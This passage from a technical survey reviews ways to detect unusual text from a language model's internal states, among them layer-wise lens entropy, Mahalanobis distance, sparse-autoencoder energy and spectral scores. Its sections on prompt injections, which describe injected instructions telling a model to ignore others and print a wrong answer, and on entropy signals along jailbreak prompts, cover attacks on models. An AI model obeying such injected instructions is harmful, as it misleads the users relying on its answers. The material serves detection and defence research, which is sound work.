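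Riccio and Maturo instead followed the word that actually came. They computed its surprisal $s_i$ at each of the $L+1$ readouts from the embedding to the output, and summarised where it changes by its resolution depth:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac12}{L}$$

Suppose a model has four layers, and one word's surprisal falls from 10 nats to 6, 4, 4 and 3, while another's falls from 10 to 9, 9, 7 and 3. Both end at the same surprisal, so an output score could not distinguish them, but the first has a resolution depth of 0.30 and the second 0.70.

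In ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, the median depth was between 0.38 and 0.50, but for 60% to 89% of words, depending on the model, surprisal completed 90% of its total change only in the top fifth of the layers. Among words with similar final surprisal, those that resolved late were more often function words, such as "and", "in" and "to". Gupta and colleagues did not hold surprisal fixed, and function words are usually easy to predict, which would explain why their finding looks like the opposite. A function word that is as surprising as a typical noun probably starts a new phrase.

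Resolution depth also helped predict how long people look at a word, beyond final surprisal and entropy. The gain was small, about 30% of what entropy adds, and it depended on the lens. Leaving out the embedding readout reduced the gain from 0.26 to 0.19 thousandths of a nat per word with the tuned lens, and from 0.22 to 0.01 with the logit lens throughout. GPT-2 and OPT use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and back, so the logit lens's embedding readout gives the next word a surprisal of tens of nats, and the drop from there dominates the result.

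Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, used the logit lens on 12 newer models with up to 72 billion parameters. For people reading English as a second language, surprisal from inner layers generally explained gaze times better than surprisal from the final layer, but the improvement was small on texts not used for fitting.

### Uncertain model or poor decoder?

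The main objection to entropy from early layers is that it may measure how poorly the lens decodes the hidden state rather than how uncertain the model is. Suppose a middle layer already encodes "noon" as the prediction, but in a direction that doesn't affect the unembedding matrix's output, and a later layer moves it to a direction that does. If the state contains nothing else, the logit lens gives all four tokens the same logit, so the entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum, even though the prediction is already determined. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the gibberish and high entropy that the logit lens often produces in early layers to this kind of mismatch.

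A trained lens reduces the mismatch, but its entropy still includes its own ignorance. Let $f$ stand for the features of the hidden state that the lens can use. The lens with the lowest average divergence gives the mean of the final distributions $p_L$ over all texts that share those features. The entropy of a mean is never lower than the mean of the entropies, so

$$q(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_L \mid f\,], \qquad H(q(f)) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,H(p_L) \mid f\,]$$

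If the model ends up certain of "noon" for half of these texts and certain of "six" for the other half, the lens gives each word a probability of 0.5. The lens's entropy is then 0.69 nats, while the output entropy is zero for every text.

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a decoder with unlimited power could recover the final distribution from any layer, so its entropy would equal the output entropy at every layer. A lens's entropy curve therefore shows how much of the final prediction a simple decoder can extract at each layer.

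Experiments also support the objection. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, applied the logit lens to sentences that people had completed. In GPT-2, the probabilities of people's answers changed sharply between the last two layers, but in Pythia-160M they rose gradually, even though the two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92.

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Irwin and colleagues (2025) found that models in the same family have similarly shaped entropy curves across layers, regardless of size. In GPT models, entropy starts high and gradually falls. In Gemma models, it starts low, rises and then falls, and Llama models follow a similar pattern with a steeper rise. They conjecture that high entropy lets a model explore more possibilities before it settles on a prediction. But differences in how the families arrange their hidden states could also produce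 these shapes. The comparison used only one prompt and 64 generated tokens per model.

Evidence also suggests that lenses read information the model uses. Belrose and colleagues erased directions from the hidden states at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The effect of erasing each direction on the tuned lens's output had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its effect on the model's output. Gupta and colleagues used a test that needs no lens. While Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced one hidden state with the state from a question about sentiment. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they replaced the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it from a certain depth onwards. That depth matched the one at which the tuned lens ranked the valid options first.

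Entropy read from an intermediate layer can help detect unusual text even if it doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. AUROC compares texts at the same layer through the same lens, and even a poor decoder may give different values for ordinary and unusual texts. A high AUROC therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is uncertain about unusual text in its middle layers. Repeating the measurement with a random matrix in place of the unembedding matrix would be a useful control. If the AUROC stayed the same, the score would have little to do with the model's predictions.

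### Prompt injections

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. Pythia 12B answered multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer. The researchers recorded the log-probability of each answer option at every layer. They then fitted two standard anomaly detectors to these layer-by-layer values, using only the normal prompts. The table gives the AUROC for one of them, the local outlier factor, which flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours. The last column gives results for a version of Mahalanobis distance at the middle layer.

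| Dataset | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54% → 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 61% → 7% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 83% → 49% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44% → 25% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 73% → 32% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
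| SciQ | 96% → 63% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens was perfect or nearly so on five datasets, and the logit lens was weaker on most. Part of that gap comes from the choice of anomaly detector. With the other detector, an isolation forest, the logit lens scored between 0.78 and 0.95 on the same five datasets. The distance, which uses a single layer, matched or beat the tuned lens on all but ARC-Challenge.

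Every attack added the same sentence, with only the wrong answer changed, and the normal prompts had nothing added. A detector could therefore have scored well by reacting to any extra sentence. Adding a harmless sentence to the normal prompts would have tested this.

### Entropy along a jailbreak prompt

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (June 2026) applies the logit lens to every token of a prompt, which gives a series of entropies at each layer. It compares summaries of the level, such as the mean and standard deviation, with summaries of the trend. One trend score, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen but up for Gemma. Another trend score, Kendall's τ, is the rank correlation between entropy and token position.

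The harmful prompts came from three benchmarks and the harmless ones from two, which makes six benchmark pairs. The researchers did not check whether the harmful prompts worked. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six pairs, with layers numbered from zero.

| Score and depth | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, about a quarter of the way (layers 8, 10, 7) | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.660 |
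| Monotonicity, about 69% (layers 22, 25, 19) | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, about 69% | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Mean entropy, about 69% | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Standard deviation, about 69% | 0.638 | 0.939 | 0.585 |
| Monotonicity, last layer | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.656 |
| Mean entropy, last layer | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |

The paper concludes that the mean and variance carry little signal and that the trend carries more, especially in the middle layers. That fits Llama and Gemma at 69% depth, but the detailed results are less clear. For Qwen, the standard deviation did as well as monotonicity. For Llama and Qwen, mean entropy scored highest at the last layer, above 0.91 for both models and higher than monotonicity for Llama. The lens at that layer is close to the model's own output.

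Some of the reported figures may be too high. None of the detailed averages is below 0.5, and Kendall's τ at Gemma's last layer is 0.553 among them but 0.458 in the results where the score's direction was fixed in advance. This suggests that the researchers reversed scores that pointed the wrong way. Their formula for the lens also omits the final normalization. If their code does too, a hidden state with a larger norm gives larger logits and lower entropy, even when the tokens are ranked in the same order.

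Monotonicity worked almost as well at layer 8 of Llama as at layer 22, although the logit lens is usually a poor decoder that early. The maximum entropy after Llama's first layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.930. A maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, so this score may simply reflect differences in length or wording between the two sets of prompts. The researchers list length and perplexity among the baselines still to test.

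A third set of harmless prompts was written to resemble harmful ones. One prompt asks for a fictional biography of somebody who commits identity theft. Against these prompts, monotonicity's average AUROC fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma, all below chance. This also suggests that the score responds to how a request is phrased rather than whether it is harmful.

### Three entropies per layer

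*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, June 2026) uses entropy to detect wrong answers. At each layer, it applies the logit lens to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the hidden state after both, and computes the entropy of each prediction. A model with 32 layers gives 96 entropies per answer. A small neural network trained on labelled answers combines them. The table compares this network with one that used only the hidden-state entropies, with the best single layer for the hidden state, and with perplexity.

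| Model | Dataset | Perplexity | Hidden state, best layer | Hidden state, all layers | All three, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | HaluEval | 0.55 | 0.70 (layer 1) | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | SQuAD2 | 0.53 | 0.75 (layer 2) | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.72 | 0.79 (layer 40) | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.80 (layer 40) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HaluEval | 0.55 | 0.63 (layer 21) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
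| | SQuAD2 | 0.53 | 0.73 (layer 4) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.61 | 0.76 (layer 27) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.72 (layer 27) | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | HaluEval | 0.59 | 0.73 (layer 10) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| | SQuAD2 | 0.65 | 0.75 (layer 11) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.86 (layer 31) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.83 (layer 31) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The best layer was the last or second-to-last on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, but ranged from layer 1 to layer 21 on the other two datasets. Combining all the layers helped in every case, and so did adding the attention and feed-forward entropies.

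Layer 31 is the last layer of Llama 3 8B, so the lens there gives the model's output, and the 0.86 on HotpotQA is an ordinary output score. The paper's entropy baseline, which adjusts for answer length, reached only 0.67 on the same data. The difference probably comes from which tokens the two scores use, since a baseline can look weak if it averages over the wrong positions.

The comparison with perplexity also favours TriLens because TriLens is trained and perplexity is not. A classifier trained on several output scores would have been a fairer comparison. Against trained detectors that use hidden states, TriLens had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 cases, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The 12 results in the last column average 0.91, while an appendix reports an average of 0.87 for the same three entropies and the same kind of network, under what the paper calls the same protocol.

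Yang and colleagues also trained the network on one dataset and tested it on another. The average AUROC was 0.85, so the network had evidently learned more than patterns specific to a single benchmark.

The attention and feed-forward entropies are especially hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, what one part adds to the hidden state is not itself a prediction of the next token. The final normalization also means that an addition of (0.03, 0.04) gives nearly the same entropy as one of (3, 4), although the second changes the hidden state a hundred times as much.

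### Entropy and surprise inside the hidden state

Researchers can also test whether the hidden state represents entropy or surprise itself, instead of decoding a prediction at each layer. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 70B. They sorted the hidden states at layer 21 of 80 by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, divided them into groups and averaged each group. They did the same for the surprisal of the token just read, for the entropy before that token appeared, and for excess surprise, the difference between those two.

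For every quantity, the averages formed a curve ordered from low values to high. In the base model, the shapes of these curves stayed similar from about layer 10 to layer 60. In the chat model writing its own answers, they changed more sharply around layer 20 and were then stable over a narrower range. Averages can form a neat curve even if individual hidden states scatter widely around it, so the curves alone don't show how accurately one could read a single token's surprisal.

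The directions also depended on the text. When the chat model read web text, its curves ran in roughly the same directions as the base model's for every quantity (cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74) except the entropy before the token just read (0.07). When it read its own answers, all the similarities were slightly negative. A detector that learned the direction of surprise from web text might therefore fail on a chatbot's own output.

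To test whether the model uses these representations, G. and Lindsey shifted the hidden states along them and measured the output entropy. Shifting layers 4 to 20 along the curve for coming entropy had almost no effect. Across targets spanning 0.93 nats, output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. Shifting layers 0 to 39 towards higher surprise raised output entropy by roughly as much as the surprise itself. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so their results are not exactly comparable. G. and Lindsey report no such test for excess surprise.

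They also tested the link between surprise and entropy without touching the hidden states. After a fixed text, they added one token, choosing sometimes a likely one and sometimes an unlikely one, and compared the entropy before it ($H$) with the entropy after it ($H'$). If $S$ is the surprisal of the added token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

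The slope $a$ was similar for the base model and the chat model. On web text, $\beta$ was near zero, so entropy rose after a token that was more surprising than expected and fell after one that was less surprising than expected. At the start of a chat answer, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token with exactly the expected surprisal. Output entropy at one position therefore carries some information about how surprising the previous token was.

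## Scoring the activations themselves: distance, density and reconstruction error

A detector can also score hidden states without decoding a prediction from them. It collects hidden states from ordinary text at one layer and measures how badly a new one fits the collection. The simplest measure is the new state's distance from the collected ones. Other detectors estimate how common similar states are, or train a network to reconstruct hidden states and use the reconstruction error as the score.

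### Mahalanobis distance

If the reference vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance of a hidden state $h$ is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

With a single coordinate, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, $\Sigma^{-1}$ also adjusts for coordinates that vary together.

Suppose the reference texts are ferry timetables and the hidden states of an invented model have two coordinates. The first, $x$, rises with the number of times of day in a text, and the second, $y$, with the number of place names. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, because longer timetables have more of both. Then

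$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 1.6\,xy + y^2}{0.36}$$

A long ferry timetable at (2, 2) has a squared distance of 4.4, so $d$ is 2.1. A school timetable at (2, −2), with many times but few places, has a squared distance of 40, so $d$ is 6.3. Both are 2.8 from the mean in a straight line, but the school timetable has a larger $d$ because ferry timetables rarely combine many times with few places.

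The distance is closely related to a density. A Gaussian (bell curve) in $D$ dimensions with this mean and covariance gives

$$-\ln p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2} d(h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma| + \tfrac{D}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

Only the first term depends on $h$, so distance and negative log-density rank hidden states identically and have the same AUROC. In the example the other two terms add up to 1.3, so the ferry timetable scores 3.5 and the school timetable 21.3. Unlike surprisals, these scores come from densities rather than probabilities, so they depend on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every hidden state would leave the distances unchanged but add $D \ln 2$ to every negative log-density. Raw density scores from different layers are therefore not comparable.

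In high dimensions, ordinary vectors are far from the mean. The average squared distance of the reference vectors is exactly $D$, so with 768 coordinates a typical distance is about 28. A hidden state at the mean would have a distance of 0 and score as ordinary, even though real hidden states are almost never there. A detector that flags only large distances therefore misses vectors that are too close to the mean, which is the same problem as with the 100 heads.

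The covariance matrix also takes a lot of data to estimate. With 768 coordinates it has 295,296 distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more reference vectors than coordinates. The usual remedy is to add a small number, such as 0.0001, to every variance. A direction in which the reference vectors never varied then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a deviation of 0.1 in that direction counts as ten standard deviations.

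Differences in vector length can also make the Mahalanobis distance less reliable. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) tested the distance on image classifiers and found a false-positive rate of 31.3% for one model and 58.2% for a similar one. It identifies the length of the feature vectors as a strong confounder and proposes normalizing them before computing the distance. These results are for images only, but the hidden states of language models also vary in length before the final normalization.

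### Subtracting the distance to a background

A large distance may only mean that a text is unusual in a way unrelated to its source. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) addressed this with the relative Mahalanobis distance and tested it on images, DNA and requests to a chatbot. AUROC improved most on DNA, by up to 15%.

That method assumes labelled reference data. As *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) writes it out, the detector computes the distance to each class $k$ and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data regardless of label:

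$$\text{RMD}_k(h) = \text{MD}_k(h) - \text{MD}_0(h)$$

The smallest of these differences is the score. Without labels there are no classes to compare, so Ren and colleagues, in their experiments on summaries and translations, fitted the second Gaussian to general web text instead. Using squared distances, this version is

$$d_{\text{reference}}(h)^2 - d_{\text{background}}(h)^2 \;=\; 2 \ln \frac{p_{\text{background}}(h)}{p_{\text{reference}}(h)} + \text{constant}$$

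It is therefore a likelihood ratio like the ones between two language models, but between two Gaussians over hidden states.

Suppose that general web text has the same mean as the ferry timetables and the same variance, 1.8, in the direction where times and places rise together. In the direction where one rises and the other falls, its variance is 5, compared with 0.2 for the timetables.

| Text (invented data) | Hidden state | Squared distance to ferry timetables | Squared distance to web text | Difference |
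|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ferry timetable | (2, 2) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Very long ferry timetable | (4, 4) | 17.8 | 17.8 | 0 |
| Bus times for a single stop | (1, −1) | 10.0 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| School timetable | (2, −2) | 40.0 | 1.6 | 38.4 |

The very long ferry timetable is more unusual than the bus times by plain distance but less unusual by relative distance, because such a long list would be just as unusual on the web in general.

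Because of the subtraction, relative distance can miss strange text that is far from both Gaussians. A meaningless list of times and places at (6, 6) would have a squared distance of 40 from each, and so a relative distance of 0, though plain distance would flag it. Relative distance suits someone looking for text from another ordinary source.

### Which errors show up at which layer

The density can be computed at any layer, so it can show at which layer an oddity first becomes detectable. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used it this way on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, 12-layer models from 2018 and 2019 whose activations have 768 coordinates. Unlike the models behind chatbots, all three can use the words on both sides of a token.

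At each layer, they fitted one Gaussian to the token vectors of 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, or about 15,000 tokens. They tried between 10 and 10,000 sentences and found little improvement beyond 1,000. A new sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' negative log-densities. (The paper calls this "surprisal", but it involves no next-token probabilities.)

Li and colleagues tested the score on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which one is acceptable and the other is not. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the unacceptable sentence gets the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was highest at layer 9 for BERT, 11 for RoBERTa and 6 for XLNet, and it dropped sharply at the last layer in all three. The researchers think this is because the last layer specialises in predicting missing words.

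RoBERTa did best, with an accuracy of 0.830. That is slightly better than the 0.801 that the BLiMP paper reported for GPT-2's output probabilities, but outputs from a larger RoBERTa had already reached 0.865.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 0.755 when the researchers kept only the variance of each coordinate and ignored the correlations. In the timetable example, this change would give the ferry timetable and the school timetable equal distances. Replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture of eight raised accuracy only to 0.849, and using the highest token score instead of the sum lowered accuracy to 0.773. Accuracy also varied with the reference text, from 0.840 with fiction to 0.797 with academic writing and 0.795 with transcribed speech.

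In the lower layers, the density score mostly tracks word frequency. Common words have vectors near the centre of the Gaussian, and rare words have vectors near the edge. This correlation weakens towards the upper layers, though a little remains in the final layers of BERT and RoBERTa. A density detector in an early layer may therefore flag a text just because it contains rare words, much as surprisal can.

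Li and colleagues then compared errors of grammar, meaning and common sense, using sentence pairs from BLiMP and seven psychology experiments. For each layer, they computed the mean difference in score between the odd and normal sentences in each pair, then divided it by the standard deviation of those differences. In RoBERTa, errors of grammar began to stand out at layers 3 and 4. Errors of meaning, such as a plane that laughs, generally did not stand out until layer 9 or later. Violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer.

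The table compares the density at RoBERTa's best layer with its output. For the output, the researchers hid the word that differs and checked whether the model gave the right word a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Error | Kind | Density | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb does not agree with its subject | Grammar | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Plural noun after "that" | Grammar | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| "eating" after "won't" | Grammar | 1.000 | 1.000 |
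| A picture respects somebody | Meaning | 0.767 | 0.754 |
| A pilot amazes an aeroplane | Meaning | 0.932 | 0.955 |
| A hamster entertains a backpack | Meaning | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Cats bake food | Meaning | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| A plane laughs on the runway | Meaning | 0.906 | 0.981 |
| A hamster lifts a backpack | Common sense | 0.750 | 0.450 |
| "Checkmate" in a game of Monopoly | Common sense | 0.583 | 0.875 |
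| A customer serves a waitress | Common sense | 0.432 | not tested |
| Prosecutors accuse sheriffs | Common sense | 0.485 | 0.939 |

On the Monopoly and sheriff sentences, the output was right about 88% and 94% of the time, while the density was no better than guessing. So a model's output can reveal an oddity that a density score misses at every layer. Sentences like the one about a hamster lifting a backpack are an exception, but the researchers made both versions of those sentences unlikely. Only about 20 of these pairs remained after they removed words that were missing from any model's vocabulary.

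The difference probably arises because "Monopoly" is an ordinary word with an ordinary vector, and is wrong only after "checkmate". The output compares two words in that exact position, while the density score measures only how well each vector resembles vectors from text in general. The comparison also favours the output because the density score sums over every token in the sentence, which adds variation unrelated to the error.

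The evidence that grammatical errors stand out in earlier layers than errors of meaning is weaker than it looks. The example in which a pilot amazes an aeroplane contains an error of meaning, yet it stood out as early as the grammatical errors did. In BERT and XLNet, only grammatical errors stood out at all. On the example with a laughing plane, BERT's density score was close to chance (0.528), even though its output was right every time.

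### Reconstruction error and rare features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a hidden state from a small number of features. In the version that Suresh and colleagues use, the feature strengths $z$ and the rebuilt hidden state $\hat{h}$ are

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $D$ is a matrix with one column per feature. Training minimises the squared error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which keeps most features at zero. If an SAE has learned from ordinary text, an unusual hidden state might be hard to rebuild, might need features that are seldom active, or both. The energy score adds the two signs together:

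$$F(h) = \frac{\|h - Dz\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the training text and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. (This is a different score from the energy computed from a model's logits.)

Suppose a hidden state has 1.5 times the median error and three active features, each with a strength of 2. If the features are active on 50%, 10% and 0.1% of the training text, they contribute 0, 4.4 and 13.8. Adding 1.5 for the error gives a total score of 19.7. A feature that is active on more than half of the training text would lower the score.

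The second term is a kind of surprisal. If every active feature had a strength of 1 and features switched on independently of each other, the probability of a particular pattern would be the product of $p_i$ for the active features and $1-p_i$ for the others. Its negative logarithm is the second term plus a constant. Real features are not independent, and because the term weights them by strength, a few strong features can outweigh many weak ones.

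Suresh and colleagues tested the score on their 25-million-parameter model, which they had trained only on stories without typos. They computed both activation scores from layer 6 of 8. The table gives the AUROC for telling clean stories from stories with typos.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
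| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The activation scores clearly beat entropy here, but entropy is a weak baseline for detecting typos. If "ferry" becomes "fwrry", the typo can raise entropy only in predictions made after the model has read the "w". The surprisal of the "w" itself would probably be very high, but the comparison did not include surprisal.

With typos in 20% of words, energy, Mahalanobis distance and entropy were also almost uncorrelated, with every pairwise correlation below 0.09 in absolute value. With typos in 80% of words, energy had a correlation of 0.66 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.43 with entropy. The scores evidently pick out different texts when typos are sparse, so combining them might work better than using any one alone.

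The reported values cast doubt on whether the two terms of the energy score are on a similar scale, as intended. The first term divides the error by its median, so it should be around 1 for typical training text, yet the mean energy of clean stories was 527.9. Either rare features make up nearly all of the score, or the code measures the error differently in the numerator and the median.

Changes of style also raised the energy. The mean was 558.0 for modern poetry, 568.7 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The score also helped choose useful training examples. When the researchers trained the model further on the 10% of typo-filled texts with the highest energy, its final loss was 2.9% lower than when they trained it on the 10% with the lowest. The difference was 1.6% when they selected texts by Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% when they selected by entropy.

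The detector flags a text when its score is more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean for clean text. With typos in 80% of words, a threshold of two standard deviations caught 99.8% of the altered stories and falsely flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. A threshold of three caught 88.6% and falsely flagged 0.2%. If one text in a hundred had this many typos, precision would be about 30% at the lower threshold and 82% at the higher one.

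They also checked how much the result depends on the layer. For each of the eight layers, they chose the best threshold for typos in 80% of words, then used Cohen's kappa to compare the classifications from every pair of layers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The values ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, so an activation score's classifications don't have to vary much with depth.

This was an easy case, though. If two layers each classified 98.8% of the texts correctly and made their mistakes independently, kappa would already be 0.95. A test on texts with fewer typos would better show whether some layers are more useful than others.

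Results on large models are less clear. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 80% of words raised the mean energy from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores of clean and altered stories overlapped more than in the small model. The researchers attribute this to typos in Llama's training data. They also classified 68% of jailbreak attempts correctly as successful or unsuccessful, using only the number of extra active features.

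*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* trains a small additional model on how the active SAE features change from one layer to the next, without labels or OOD examples.

For images, the best layer depends on what is unusual about the image. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of image classifiers and compared each image's features with the average for its predicted class. Textures and artificially corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, while drawings and other renditions of familiar objects did so in the last layer. Adding intermediate layers to the last layer improved the AUROC on every dataset, but the researchers did not test text.

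### The spread of recent hidden states

The scores so far treat each hidden state separately or average over a text. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how the hidden states vary within a moving window as the model generates text. For each token, it joins the vectors from several layers into one long vector. It then stacks these long vectors for the last $N$ tokens into a matrix and computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of its covariance, which measure how much the vectors vary in each of their main directions.

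From the eigenvalues they calculate 22 numbers per window, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the spectral entropy

$$S = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

$S$ has the same form as predictive entropy but does not measure uncertainty about the next token. It is 0.64 for eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, where most variation is in one direction, and 1.10 for three equal eigenvalues.

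Other numbers compare the eigenvalues with those of pure noise. If all entries of the matrix were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the nonzero eigenvalues for vectors of $D$ coordinates would fall mostly between

$$\left(1-\sqrt{D/N}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{D/N}\right)^2$$

a result known as the Marchenko–Pastur law. For 50 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, the range is roughly 65 to 101. An eigenvalue of 500 would show that the tokens share a strong common direction. Ettori and colleagues expect the eigenvalues to move closer to the noise range when the input is OOD or the answer is false.

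The law is a useful reference point, though real hidden states do not meet its conditions. The paper argues that their coordinates have means near zero and are only weakly correlated. But outlier dimensions like those in Pythia can dominate the covariance whatever the text is about.

A small recurrent network reads the 22 numbers window by window and outputs a classification. The OOD test used general-knowledge questions as the ordinary inputs and questions about European law as the unusual ones. The table gives AUROCs for three Llama models. ODIN is a version of MSP that changes the temperature and slightly perturbs the input.

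| Score | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 0.855 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| Cosine distance | 0.819 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| Energy from the logits | 0.832 | 0.852 | 0.890 |
| ODIN | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| MSP | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.720 |

EigenTrack far outperforms MSP, but Ettori and colleagues trained its network on labelled examples of both general and legal questions, while the other scores were built without any unusual examples. Even with those labels, it beat cosine distance by only 0.004 and ODIN by 0.003 on the largest model. The OOD test used only this pair of datasets, and a network trained to separate them may have learned little about other kinds of unusual text.

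### One Gaussian or a learned density

A Gaussian can fit hidden states poorly, for example if they form several clusters. A diffusion model makes weaker assumptions. It learns to remove noise added to its training data, which gives an estimate of $g(h) = \nabla \ln p(h)$, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared the two approaches on models they left unchanged. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a text and fitted both detectors to unlabelled ordinary examples only. The first detector is the Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a diffusion model with about 8 million parameters and computes

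$$T(h) = \frac{\|g(h)\|^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\,\nabla g(h)}$$

The numerator measures how steeply the log-density changes at $h$, and the denominator measures how sharply it curves.

For example, if the distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, $g(h)$ is $-h$ and the denominator is $D$, so $T$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $D$. $T$ is close to 1 for typical vectors, about 4 for vectors twice as long, and 0 at the mean. ReSCOPED learns which values of $T$ are common in ordinary text and flags rare ones in either direction, so it can catch a vector that is unusually close to the mean, which plain distance can't.

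The first pair of columns below gives AUROCs for CLINC150, where the unusual texts are requests that fit none of an assistant's known tasks. In the second pair, the ordinary texts are sentences from film reviews and the unusual ones come from other collections.

| Model | CLINC150: distance | CLINC150: ReSCOPED | Reviews: distance | Reviews: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
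| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

With the largest model, the two detectors are practically tied. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models improve, because better hidden states let simple methods detect the differences. The gap on film reviews shrinks from 0.175 to 0.002 across the Qwen3 models. They found the same pattern on images, where the average gap on a difficult benchmark fell from 0.093 to 0.005 between the smallest and largest models.

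Plain distance was at least as good as ReSCOPED in seven of the eight comparisons, and its only training is estimating a mean and a covariance. It did not always do better with larger models, since its best result on film reviews came from BERT. The table has no output score for Qwen3, so it can't show whether either detector beats perplexity.

Both detectors can run before the model writes anything, because reading the prompt produces the hidden states. For Qwen3 4B, ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Its scores were unstable over the first few tokens of a request, when the average covers little text.

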